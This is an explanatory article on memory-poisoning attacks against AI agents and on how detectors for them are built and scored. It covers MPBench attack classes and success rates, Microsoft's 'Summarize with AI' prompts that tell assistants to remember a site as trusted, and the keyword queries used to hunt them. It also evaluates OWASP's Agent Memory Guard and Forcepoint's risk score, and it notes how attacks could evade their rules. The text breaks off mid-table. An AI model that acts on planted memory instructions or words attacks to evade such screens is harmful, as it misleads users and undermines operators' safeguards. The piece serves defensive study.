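# Detecting attempts to plant false memories or new standing instructions in AI agents, and the cost of false alarms

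## How an agent's memory and instructions get changed, and how a detector is scored

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can read email, search the web, edit files or send a payment. The model works from its context window, the text it can process at one time, and carries nothing over to the next session. To make up for this, developers give the agent persistent memory, which is information it stores in one session and reads back in later ones. They also let it load an instruction file, a text file of standing instructions that it reads at the start of a session and can sometimes edit.

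Memory poisoning means getting a false fact or an unauthorised instruction into either of these. It is closely related to prompt injection, which is text in the agent's input that the agent treats as an instruction although its author has no authority to instruct it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates a user's wishes and has the agent forward outgoing invoices to a stranger's address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the instruction as a user preference and forward every later invoice too, long after the email has left its context. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, says that the effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, while a planted memory may come back weeks later in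 a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker.

A detector for such attempts examines memory writes (the storing, changing or deleting of entries), the entries already in the store, or the agent's later behaviour, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It can miss a poisoned entry or flag a legitimate update, meaning a write that the user or operator asked for or would accept on seeing it. Agents make legitimate updates all the time, so flagging even a small fraction of them produces a lot of false alarms.

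### From a conversation to a stored entry and back

Most memory systems follow roughly the same sequence, and *MemFactory* (2026), a framework for training and running them, gives each step its own component. An extractor turns the raw conversation into separate entries that record facts, experiences or insights. An updater compares each candidate entry with what the store already holds and picks one of four operations: add, delete, update or none. If the store holds "the office is in York" and the user says it has moved to Leeds, the updater should pick update. In a later session, a retriever looks for the entries most relevant to the new request, and the system puts them into the context alongside it.

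Retrieval usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. The retriever computes an embedding for the request and returns the nearest entries. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that the ranking does not account for trust, so a convincing planted entry can rank as high as a genuine one.

Some systems store memory in files instead of using embeddings. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation gives the example of a user who wants help with a customer-service ticket. The model requests a listing of its memory directory, and the developer's application returns the names of two files, one on service guidelines and one on refunds. The model then requests the guidelines and uses the returned text to draft its answer. It changes memory in the same way, by requesting commands that create, rename or delete files,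 or replace or insert text. Because the application carries out every command, a developer can easily check a write before it happens. Anthropic's interface also adds an instruction to the prompt to look at the memory directory before doing anything else, so the model encounters a poisoned file there early in the next task.

The five open-source systems that Yang and colleagues tested differ a good deal in what they keep. A-MEM saves each session as a note and links it to related notes, Mem0 uses a language model to extract individual facts, and Graphiti breaks sessions down into entities and relations. Letta keeps a "core" block that is included in every session regardless of the request. Memora stores facts along with the original episodes they came from, so retrieving a harmless fact can also bring back the whole episode.

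Defenders can check an entry before the system stores it (write-time screening) or when the system retrieves it (read-time screening). *The Price of Safety* adds another stage where they can intervene, just before a memory affects a decision.

### Instruction files

Instruction files skip the extraction and ranking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looks for files named CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it starts in the folder where the user launched it, goes up through the parent folders, and joins every CLAUDE.md it finds, outermost folder first. It loads those in subfolders only when it reads something there. An organisation can install one CLAUDE.md for everybody, a user can keep a personal one, and a team can share one for a project through version control. Claude Code also keeps an "auto memory" of notes it writes for itself, and loads the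 first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it in every session.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works similarly with files named AGENTS.md. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads a global file first, then at most one file per folder from the project's root down to the current folder. Guidance closer to the current folder overrides earlier guidance because it comes later in the combined prompt. By default, Codex stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB. It rebuilds the combined instructions on each run.

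A line planted in such a file is useful to an attacker because the agent sees it in every session the file covers, whether or not a query matches it. The risk is somewhat limited because Anthropic treats CLAUDE.md as context, not as enforced configuration. The model may not follow a planted rule, and the program applies its separate permission settings whatever the file contains.

### Routes into memory and classes of attack

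How does an outsider's text get written down in the first place? Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, classify the routes by what starts a write and by what decides its content. They describe four write channels:

- **Explicit instruction.** Text in the input tells the agent to store something, and the agent stores it as told.
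- **System-prompt policy.** The developer's opening instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the model judges each thing it reads against that policy.
- **Compaction.** When the context window fills up or the session ends, the agent condenses the history into a summary and stores the summary.
- **Experience to procedure.** After finishing a task, the agent writes the steps down as a reusable skill.

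An explicit instruction produces what the paper calls a direct write. The other channels produce inferred writes, in which the model's own reasoning determines the content. This matters for detection because an inferred write may contain no sentence that an outsider wrote.

The paper's benchmark, MPBench, has six attack classes. In *explicit command insertion*, a document or web page contains an order to remember something. In *conditional command insertion*, the order takes effect only when the user gives some common reply such as "yes". *Salience-driven compaction poisoning* repeats a claim until it ends up in the summary. *Policy-conformant fact injection* presents a fabrication as ordinary knowledge. *False precedent insertion* supplies a made-up record of a past success for the agent to copy, and *skill-procedure insertion* adds an extra step to a task that the agent then saves as a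 skill.

Dash and colleagues ran these against two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. After each session, a language model judged whether the store now contained the target instruction, and a follow-up session tested whether the agent acted on it. They call the share of attempts that stored the instruction the "attack success rate", though "write success" is a better name because the agent's behaviour has not yet changed. They calculated how often the agent acted on the instruction only for cases where the write had succeeded, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts in which the agent stored the instruction and then acted on it.

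| Attack class | Signal | Write success, OpenClaw | Write success, Hermes | Written and acted on, OpenClaw | Written and acted on, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | strong | 18.3% | 42.7% | 8.1% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | strong | 67.9% | 76.0% | 9.4% | 70.5% |
| Salience-driven compaction | strong | 45.1% | 85.2% | 5.1% | 59.5% |
| Policy-conformant fact | weak | 8.3% | 64.5% | 0.5% | 27.2% |
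| False precedent | weak | 31.7% | 73.3% | 3.7% | 26.0% |
| Skill procedure | weak | n/a | 58.3% | n/a | 36.0% |

The authors give two reasons why Hermes does so much worse. It has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the agent calls a search tool. The same two features make an agent useful over long tasks. I would not read the percentages as forecasts, because both agents ran on a single model (GPT-OSS-120B), a language model generated the test cases, and for email, Slack and web browsing the attack text arrived as a labelled block in the prompt instead of through a real tool call.

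The "signal" column records whether the attack text contains markers that a reader or a program could spot in the raw input. Dash and colleagues list the usual markers of explicit commands as "remember", "save", "add to memory", "the user prefers", "always" and "from now on". Users also type all of these phrases. Weak-signal attacks have no such markers, and the agent stores them because they look like useful information. *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, instead classifies attacks by what the attacker wants to change (a fact, a preference, an instruction or a state) and by whether the text arrives through user input, a tool's result or another agent.

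### What happens to a planted entry afterwards

A successful write is only the start. MemoryDojo, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, runs agents through 155 sequences of tasks, and in each session the system retrieves memories, lets the agent work, and then writes the session to memory. The researchers append the attacker's text to one tool result and afterwards leave the agent alone. They keep four things apart:

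- **Insertion**: after that session's write, the store contains the planted content, whether word for word, in a reworded form or as a fragment.
- **Retrieval**: a later session's context contains it.
- **Persistence**: what comes back is the original poisoned entry.
- **Propagation**: what comes back is a descendant, because a later write has copied the content into a new entry or into one that used to be clean.

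On tasks within one domain, with unoptimised attack text and the model GPT-5.6 Luna, insertion succeeded in over 97% of runs for four of the five systems. The rate for Mem0 was 60.75%, probably because its fact extraction loses some of the text. Retrieval rates varied more, from 89.84% of later sessions in A-MEM to 33.43% in Graphiti. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the attacker's text exactly, but its search did not return it. In four systems, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only about a quarter of the sessions that retrieved poisoned content.

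Propagation makes poisoned memory harder to clean up. In A-MEM, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned content retrieved at least one descendant of the original entry, so deleting the original could leave the instruction in memory. When the memory was first filled with around 50 sessions of harmless conversation, retrieval of the planted content fell in all five systems, and in Letta it no longer changed behaviour in any run.

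### Authority and truth

The sentence "From now on, answer in French" is a preference the agent should save when it comes from the user, but a mild attack when it comes from a web page the agent happens to open. Because the wording is the same in both cases, something other than the wording must make the second one poisoning.

Judging a stored instruction requires knowing whether its source had the authority to give it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes labelling each memory entry, when it is written, as coming from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. The label records the entry's provenance, meaning where it came from, and is based on the channel through which the text arrived. The wording can't be used to determine provenance because agents rewrite what they read. If an agent summarises a hostile web page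 in its own style, the summary will later look like the agent's own harmless memory. Louck's scheme therefore gives the summary the trust level of its least trusted source. The scheme's guarantees hold only if the channels are authentic. If a tool labelled as trusted is compromised, everything it returns is also wrongly labelled as trusted.

Whether a source has the authority to instruct an agent does not settle whether its factual claims are true. A web page has no right to give the agent orders, but it may be correct about a museum's opening hours. Karunanidhi (2026) makes this point in *Utility Under Attack* about Aegis, a memory layer that labels entries by channel, and then describes an attack that used ordinary conversational statements with false content, such as that the user has 15 Spotify playlists when there are 20. These statements made up 1.2% of the stored material, and they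 reduced accuracy on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, from 0.850 to 0.300. A screening pipeline that caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections rejected none of the 360 false memories.

Karunanidhi takes this to be a limit on any screening that looks only at the text, and the argument seems right. A filter could reject "15 playlists" only if it already knew that the number was 20, and then nobody would need the memory. Entries can still be checked against an external source, though this is easier for some facts than others. A company can, for example, look up a supplier's bank details in its own register. Cryptographic signatures do not solve this problem. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes that a valid signature proves that an authorised component wrote an entry, but not that the entry is true, so a hijacked plugin with write permission can sign false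 entries.

Poisoning therefore means planting either a false fact or an instruction whose source had no authority to cause the write. A user who misremembers a flight time also puts a falsehood into memory, but that is an error rather than an attack, and a detector should not be penalized for missing it. Preferences can fit both forms. In one MPBench example, a web page states that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. The statement is phrased as a fact but works as an instruction, and only the user can confirm whether the preference is real.

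### Six example writes

The following six cases let readers compare detectors that otherwise have little in common. The routes extend MPBench's channels to include instruction files, which the benchmark does not single out.

| | What happens | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The user asks the agent to answer in French from now on, and the agent saves this | explicit instruction | legitimate |
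| (b) | A web page contains a request that AI assistants remember the site as a trusted source | explicit instruction | attack: no authority |
| (c) | The agent reads a project file and stores "this repository uses pnpm" (a tool that installs JavaScript packages) | inferred, from policy | legitimate: true, and the user would accept it |
| (d) | A document states a false payments contact in plain factual prose | inferred, from policy | attack: false |
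| (e) | The user has the agent add "run tests before committing" to its instruction file | explicit instruction | legitimate |
| (f) | An installed add-on tells the agent to add a standing rule to that file | explicit instruction | attack: no authority |

Each attack resembles a legitimate case. Cases (a) and (b) both ask for something to last beyond the session. Cases (c) and (d) are both declarative sentences that the agent found in a file, with no command. Cases (e) and (f) make the same kind of change to the same file. The legitimate cases are ordinary. The sample file in OpenAI's documentation includes instructions for Codex to prefer pnpm and to run the tests after changing JavaScript files, and Anthropic gives a rule about testing before each commit (a change recorded in version control) as an example of good practice.

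Case (f) is the most debatable, because a user who installs an add-on allows it to run, and some add-ons are meant to set conventions for a project. The case assumes a rule that the user did not ask for and would not accept.

### Scoring a detector

A detector's *detection rate* is the share of poisoning attempts that it flags (also called recall or the true-positive rate). Its *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are real attempts, and the *base rate* is the share of screened inputs that are attempts.

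Researchers can measure the detection rate and the false-positive rate on a test set. Precision is what the person reading the alarms experiences, and it depends on the base rate as well:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all inputs that are attacks and raise an alarm. The denominator is that share plus the share of all inputs that are legitimate and raise an alarm.

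Suppose 1% of memory writes are poisoning attempts, and a detector flags 95% of attempts and 5% of legitimate writes. Out of 10,000 writes, 100 are attempts, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 legitimate writes. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, so precision is about 16%. Flagging every attempt would raise precision only to about 17% (100 of 595 alarms), while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to about 66%.

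This is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. MPBench has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 benign ones, a base rate of 52%, and the same detector would have 95% precision on it. Nobody seems to have a good figure for the base rate in ordinary use, and it surely differs between an agent that browses the open web and one that only reads a company's own files.

A detector's detection rate and false-alarm rate need to be reported together, as results from real detectors show. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defences on MPBench. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as a guard, flagged 67.67% of the attacks and 1.00% of the benign inputs. If 1% of inputs were attacks, about 41% of its alarms would be real. DataFilter flagged 23.00% of the attacks and 53.33% of the benign inputs, so an alarm from it made an attack less likely. The overall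 detection rate also depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. PromptArmor caught 84.44% of the strong-signal attacks and 42.50% of the weak-signal ones, so its overall rate would have been lower on a test set with a larger share of weak-signal attacks.

Sometimes a test produces no false alarms at all. That does not put the false-positive rate at zero. If the true rate is p, and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no alarm in n legitimate samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

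upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a detector raises no alarms on 100 legitimate samples, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.95%. With 300 samples the upper limit is 0.99%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. For the detector above, with its 95% detection rate and a base rate of 1%, precision could be as low as about 25% after no false alarms on 100 samples. With 3,000 samples, the lower limit is about 90%.

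The formula also works for misses, but it assumes independent samples. Zero refusals in Karunanidhi's 360 false memories would put the upper limit on the detection rate at 0.8% if the memories were independent. But Karunanidhi wrote three restatements of the same falsehood for each question, so there were only 120 different falsehoods, which raises the limit to about 2.5%. Similarly, a thousand legitimate samples built from one template, such as "the user prefers X", provide much less evidence about false alarms than a thousand writes from a thousand different users.

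## Searching links for the word "remember": Microsoft's queries of February 2026

In February 2026 Microsoft published a keyword search, about the simplest detector anyone could build, along with the real attempts that led to it. Its security researchers had found websites with buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Each button links to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude, and the link contains a prompt to write a summary. When a reader clicks, the assistant opens in the reader's own account with the prompt already in the input box, and runs it. In the cases that worried the researchers, the prompt also included an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source, or to recommend it first.

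Microsoft calls this *AI recommendation poisoning* and compares it to search-engine poisoning, which manipulates search results to rank a site higher, and to adware, which stays on a user's machine and keeps promoting the same brands. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, lists the attempt to write to memory under memory poisoning (AML.T0080). Security teams can use that number to classify incidents of the same kind consistently, whichever product detected them.

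Defences that rely on provenance have trouble with this route because the text arrives in the box where the user types. Louck's channel-based scheme would record it as the user's own request unless the application marks pre-filled text separately.

### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), researcher Noam Kochavi explains that his team was originally hunting for "re-prompt" attacks, in which a pre-filled prompt sends the assistant to a malicious website for further instructions. The team went through links in emails and messages that opened an assistant with a prompt attached. Most of the links he describes were innocent, because assistants support such links on purpose. One prompt stood out because it contained the word "remember". It led to an education service's website, which had a row of summary buttons for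 all the major assistants.

The team then widened the search to 60 days of links in email traffic and counted 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. Every company was a real business, and one sold security products. A list of known malicious sites would have been little help, so the researchers had to look at the text of the prompts.

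Most of the prompts that Microsoft quotes are instructions to treat a site as an authority on a subject, such as cryptocurrency or a health topic. The most aggressive ones put a paragraph of advertising copy into memory, including product features. The researchers also worry that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may trust the comments strangers have posted there.

Free tools make the links easy to produce. Microsoft names CiteMET, a JavaScript package with ready-made code for the buttons, and AI Share URL Creator, a web page that generates the links by point and click. Their makers advertise them as a "growth hack" for getting language models to cite a site more often. Shared tools probably also explain why prompts from unrelated companies are so similar. This similarity makes the prompts easier to find with a keyword search, as long as the templates keep their wording.

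### The query, line by line

Microsoft published three queries for Defender, its security product. They are hunting queries, meaning searches that an analyst runs over stored logs, so they block nothing and delete nothing. The one for email works as follows:

1. It starts from a table named `EmailUrlInfo`, which, according to Microsoft's documentation, holds the full address of each link in an email's subject, body or attachments.
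2. It keeps the links whose domain contains one of seven names: copilot, chatgpt, gemini, claude, perplexity, grok or openai.
3. It splits each address into its parts, so that the parameters after the question mark become separate fields.
4. It takes the parameter called `prompt` or, where there is none, the one called `q`, and decodes it into ordinary text.
5. It keeps the link if the decoded text contains any of seven words: remember, memory, trusted, authoritative, future, citation or cite.

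The second query does the same for messages in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, and the third for links that users clicked.

Without the decoding in step 4, the search could miss links that contain "remember". Web addresses can't contain spaces, so a space usually appears in a link as `%20`. The operator in steps 2 and 5, `has_any`, ignores capitals but matches only whole terms, which Microsoft defines as unbroken runs of letters and digits. In an undecoded link, "and remember" would appear as `and%20remember`, whose second term is "20remember" rather than "remember".

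Whole-word matching prevents some false alarms and causes some misses. A link containing "the sources cited in this article" does not match "cite", and "citations" does not match "citation". The same rule applies to domain names. The Copilot address advertised at the top of Microsoft's post joins "m365" and "copilot" into one term, so by the documented rule step 2 should drop links to it. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes a screenshot of a real site with buttons for six assistants, one of them labelled "Google AI". If that button leads to Google's search domain instead of Gemini's, the query drops it too.

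### Single words and longer phrases

Above the queries, Microsoft gives security teams a list of terms to search for: "remember", "trusted source", "in future conversations", "authoritative source", and "cite" or "citation". The queries shorten "trusted source" to "trusted", "in future conversations" to "future" and "authoritative source" to "authoritative", and add "memory".

With whole-word matching, every prompt that matches one of the phrases also matches one of the single words, because each phrase contains one. The single words can therefore only add alarms. Some of these could be real attempts with unusual wording, but the published examples include none, because all seven prompts that Microsoft quotes from its findings also match the phrase list. "Remember" and "memory" would be enough to catch all seven, since six contain "remember" and the other asks the assistant to keep a site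 "in your memory". The other five words catch no additional prompts among these examples, though seven prompts picked for a blog post may not be typical of the 50.

The false alarms are easier to see. The table below applies both lists to six harmless prompts that a website or a colleague might put in a link. The first is close to an example Kochavi gives of an innocent button, and the others are invented.

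| Harmless prompt in a link | Seven single words | Longer phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise this article in three bullets | no match | no match |
| Summarise this paper and cite the passages you use | flagged ("cite") | flagged ("cite") |
| What does this report predict for the future of rail? | flagged ("future") | no match |
| Compare the memory in these two laptops | flagged ("memory") | no match |
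| Quiz me until I remember these verbs | flagged ("remember") | flagged ("remember") |
| List the sources cited in this article | no match | no match |

The single words flag four of the six prompts, and the phrases flag two. These prompts don't measure how often such links occur, but they show which words cause the alarms. "Future" and "memory" are common words that appear in prompts about ordinary subjects, and restoring the longer phrases would remove those two alarms. It would not help with "cite", which is on both lists. Asking an assistant for sources is sensible, and Microsoft itself gives "cite sources when summarizing research" as an example of a rule that users legitimately store. A university library that put this rule into a link for its students would trigger the query.

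### The missing denominator

Microsoft does not report how many links matched the query in total, so readers cannot calculate its precision, the share of its alarms that are real. Kochavi says in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that there were "many, many innocent examples", but he seems to be talking about pre-filled links in general and does not say how many harmless links contained a keyword.

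Precision depends heavily on the missing number. Suppose the 50 promotional prompts are among 5,000 harmless ones, and the search catches all 50. If the longer phrases match 1% of the harmless prompts, they produce 50 false alarms, and half of all alarms are real. If the single words match 3%, they produce 150, and a quarter of all alarms are real. The 5,000 and both percentages are made up, but an organisation could measure its own in an afternoon by running the two lists over its logs and reading the results.

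Anyone measuring the query's precision would have to choose between counting links and counting distinct prompts. The researchers counted distinct prompts, but the query returns links, and a newsletter that reaches a thousand mailboxes can put the same link into the results many times. Grouping the results by prompt would turn a thousand false alarms into one, and the decoded prompt is usually short enough to judge at a glance. Low precision is therefore more tolerable here than in a filter that blocks memory writes without human review.

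The detection rate is also unknown. Microsoft's researchers picked out prompts by words like "remember" and "in future conversations", which would explain Microsoft's observation that every prompt it found contained such a command. A promotional prompt with other wording would probably not be among the 50. Two examples in Microsoft's own post suggest what such prompts could look like. An instruction to recommend a company first contains none of the seven words, and neither does the planted memory in the opening scenario, which calls a fictitious firm the best cloud provider for enterprise investments.

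A match is also only evidence of an attempt. Microsoft does not report how many clicks led to a stored memory. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in multiple cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported in Copilot. In the one demonstration, on a fictional productivity website, a click did leave an entry behind. As The Decoder describes the screenshot, the assistant recorded that it had summarised an article and treated the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. Kochavi suggests that organisations with access to their assistants' stored memories look through those too, but a search for the same seven words could easily miss an entry like this one, because the assistant had reworded the command to remember as a statement about the user.

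The third query searches for clicks, which can help find users whose assistant's memory needs checking. Its table contains only clicks that passed through Safe Links, Microsoft's link-checking service, and according to Microsoft's documentation these come from email, Teams and Office apps. Most of the buttons are on websites, and the table does not record clicks on those in a browser. To cover them, Microsoft suggests applying similar logic to web proxy logs or browser history. The query also returns both allowed and blocked clicks, so an analyst should check the column that shows which is which before telling a user that their assistant may have a false memory.

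Nobody seems to have filled these gaps since. The podcast, which appeared later in February, repeats the original figures, and Microsoft's post still had the same counts and queries in September 2026. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, wrongly gives "over 50 companies", apparently by counting prompts as companies. Outside researchers would find the original count hard to repeat with the published queries, since the hunting page can search only the last 30 days and the count covered 60.

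### What never reaches the search

All three queries search only the addresses of links, so they miss instructions in the body of an email, in a document or in the text of a web page, even if those instructions contain all seven words.

Ordinary web pages contain plenty of instructions to AI agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes two searches for them, one by Google and one by the security company Forcepoint. Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month and found that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Site owners had hidden some of the text by shrinking it to a single pixel or placing it in the page's metadata. Forcepoint also searched for keywords, such as "If you are an LLM", and had the same difficulty as Microsoft, because some of the instructions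 are pranks or harmless guidance, such as "Tweet like a bird", which Google found.

Neither search measured how much of this text ends up in memory. Forcepoint has since described a threat model in which hidden text on a page could become a lasting "fact" in an agent's memory, which TechRadar covered in *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026). A search of link addresses would not detect any step in that process.

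This determines the result for most of the six example writes before the keywords matter. The middle column below shows the query's result for each case as the first section describes it. The right-hand column shows the result if the same request or statement had arrived as a pre-filled prompt in an emailed link.

| Case | As described | Same wording in an emailed link |
|---|---|---|
| (a) user asks for answers in French | not seen, no false alarm | no match, no false alarm |
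| (b) web page asks assistants to remember it as a trusted source | not seen, missed | flagged, correctly |
| (c) "this repository uses pnpm" | not seen, no false alarm | no match, no false alarm |
| (d) false payments contact in plain prose | not seen, missed | no match, missed |
| (e) user adds "run tests before committing" | not seen, no false alarm | no match, no false alarm |
| (f) add-on asks for a standing rule | not seen, missed | missed, unless the rule happens to contain a keyword |

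As described, the query misses all three attacks and raises no false alarms, the same result as having no detector. It catches (b) in link form, the case that most resembles the prompts Microsoft found, and still flags none of the legitimate writes. The lack of false alarms depends on the exact wording, though. If the user in (a) had emailed a colleague a link containing "remember to answer in French", the query would have flagged it.

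## Rules and risk scores applied before a memory is saved

A screen in front of the memory store can check entries that a search of link addresses misses, because it acts when the agent saves text, however that text reached the agent. The simplest screens use fixed rules, which run in microseconds and make clear why an alarm went off.

OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, lists memory poisoning as ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning", in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of that entry, gives MemoryTrap as an example, a flaw that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code. A developer copied a code repository and agreed when Claude Code suggested installing some missing packages. The malicious content then reached the agent's persistent memory, its system prompt and its hooks, which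 are scripts that run automatically at set points in its work. From there it could influence sessions in unrelated projects, even after a reboot. After Cisco reported the flaw, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt.

### One write through Agent Memory Guard

Agent Memory Guard, an open-source Python library that sits between an agent and its memory store, is OWASP's reference implementation of a defence against ASI06. According to OWASP's documentation, the agent stores an entry by calling the guard's write function with a text and a key, which works much like a file name. The guard runs its detectors and looks up their findings in a policy file. It then allows the write, redacts part of it, quarantines it or blocks it. Memgar, a similar tool, can also send an entry to a person for approval.

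The documentation shows three example writes. The guard allows a note under `session.notes` about discussing the third-quarter roadmap. It redacts a GitHub access token under `session.creds`. It blocks a command under `agent.goal` to ignore previous instructions and email an outsider.

The detectors check for injection phrases, secrets and personal data, changes to protected keys, entries of unusual size, and keys that change unusually fast. The sample policy protects `identity.role` and everything under `system`. It blocks injection phrases and changes to those keys, redacts secrets, quarantines oversized entries, and allows everything else.

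A separate check covers entries that should never change, such as `identity.user_id`. The guard keeps a SHA-256 hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text is altered. This can reveal a change that bypassed the write function, such as one made by a program the user installed. The hash can't show whether the original value was correct, and it suits only a few kinds of entry. It wouldn't suit a payments contact, for example, because that entry has to be updated when people change jobs.

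Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* points out that an attacker gains nothing from knowing which keys the guard protects, because the check depends on where an entry goes and ignores its wording. For the same reason, when somebody changes `identity.role`, the guard can't tell a real promotion from a fake one. The guard also takes snapshots so an operator can restore an earlier state, but restoring one loses every legitimate update made since.

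The sample policy does not reliably tell the attack from the legitimate write in any of the three example pairs. The guard stores both the pnpm note in (c) and the false payments contact in (d), because neither contains anything the detectors look for. For (a) and (b), the result depends on the list of injection phrases. A list limited to commands to ignore earlier instructions lets both writes through. If the list includes both "from now on" and "remember", the guard blocks the user's request for French as well as the website's request for trust. The guard checks the file edits in (e) and (f) only if the developer routes them through it. If the developer also puts the file under a protected key, the policy blocks both the user's rule about running tests and the add-on's rule.

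### A benchmark with 15 harmless samples

The project's own benchmark has 40 attacks and 15 harmless samples. Help Net Security reports that the guard caught 37 of the attacks (92.5%) and raised no false alarms. The median check took 59 microseconds.

Much of this has little to do with planted beliefs. The guard caught 83% of the cases with sensitive data, missing two, and 80% of the oversized entries, missing one. Those rates work out to 12 cases of the first kind and five of the second, which leaves 23 for injection phrases and changes to protected keys, all of which the guard caught. A password in an agent's memory is a security problem, but it doesn't make the agent believe anything false. None of the four attack categories covers a plain false statement like (d).

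The zero false alarms are weak evidence too. By the formula in the first section, zero false alarms on 15 samples is consistent with a false-positive rate as high as about 18%. If 1% of writes are poisoning attempts and the detection rate holds, precision could be anywhere from about 5% to 100%. Help Net Security gives the benchmark's precision as 100%. That is correct for these 55 cases, but a prospective user can infer almost nothing from it about the alarms to expect.

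Two of the three misses were access keys, one from GitHub and one from Google, that were slightly longer than the detector's pattern allowed. Vaishnavi Gudur, who created the project, told Help Net Security that the fixed lengths were deliberate. A looser pattern would catch more keys but would also match random strings of letters and digits, which are common in technical work. However, the fixed-length pattern goes out of date whenever a provider lengthens its keys. The third miss was a data structure of 58,913 bytes, just under the 64-kilobyte limit. In normal use, a second rule that looks for tenfold growth in an entry would have caught it, but the benchmark starts each case with an empty guard, so there was no earlier size to compare.

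Karunanidhi reports false alarms on a much larger sample of ordinary text, from the screening pipeline in Aegis. While the benchmark's conversations were being loaded into memory, the pipeline refused 109 of 124,462 exchanges (0.088%), all as suspected leaks of passwords or keys. The refused exchanges were about software configuration and contained strings shaped like passwords. The rate is very low, but it is for a different set of rules, and the refusals would fall mostly on people who often discuss configuration.

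Karunanidhi also measured each stage of the pipeline separately. The rules for injection phrases caught only 14.4% of 263 direct injections, the same share as a simple list of text patterns, and none of 250 indirect ones. The stage that looks for secrets caught 155 of the indirect injections because their text contained strings that resembled credentials. Karunanidhi doesn't count these as detected injections, which seems right, since an attack without such a string would have passed. The low rates for the injection rules came from attacks in other people's collections. They are a reason for caution about Agent Memory Guard's perfect score on injection phrases, which was measured on attacks that its own project had picked by hand.

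### Later versions and evasion

A GitHub post on the project, also titled *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, announces version 0.3.0 and claims a detection rate of 94.2% on AgentThreatBench with machine learning switched on. It gives no false-positive rate. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentThreatBench*, the published benchmark has 24 samples in three tasks, and only ten samples, some of them clean, concern memory poisoning. No score on 24 or fewer samples rounds to 94.2%, so the figure must come from repeated runs or a different set of cases.

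AgentThreatBench gives an agent a memory store with planted entries and checks whether the agent's answer is correct and free of the attacker's marker. An agent can pass by ignoring a bad entry it has read, whereas a guard has to recognise the entry. Calculating a detection rate for the guard therefore requires converting the benchmark's scores, and the post doesn't explain how.

Because the code and the sample policy are public, an attacker can read the rules and word an attack to avoid them. Gudur calls the rules "a first layer" for this reason. Help Net Security notes that the checks for secrets are particularly vulnerable because they match literal characters and can miss disguised text. The project plans to add attacks written with knowledge of the rules to AgentThreatBench, and to let teams add private detectors. It does not seem to have published results from such attacks yet, so the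 92.5% covers only attackers who make no effort to avoid the guard.

### Forcepoint's risk score

A single rule has to be strict or lenient, while a score can collect weak evidence from several. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, proposes one on behalf of Forcepoint. The score checks a memory after the agent has extracted it and before the store accepts it, and it adds points for four signals:

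- 30 points for a phrase aimed at future behaviour, such as "from now on" or "remember this"
- 30 points for a domain, contact or vendor that the organisation has not encountered before
- 40 points for a contradiction with an existing memory
- 20 points for a change to a sensitive subject, such as payments, banking or security contacts

Faizan also rates the source of a memory, with a company wiki as low risk, workplace tools such as Slack as medium and unknown web pages as high, but assigns no points to these levels. The system can refuse a memory with a high score, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it.

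The table applies the four signals to the example writes and to a supplier's change of bank details. It assumes that the score is based on the original wording, that the website in (b) and the contact in (d) are new to the organisation, and that the add-on in (f) uses a phrase like "from now on".

| Write | Future phrase | New contact or domain | Contradiction | Sensitive subject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
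| (a) user wants answers in French | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| (a) after an earlier request for English | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 70 |
| (b) web page asks for trust | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| (c) "this repository uses pnpm" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (d) false payments contact, none on record | 0 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
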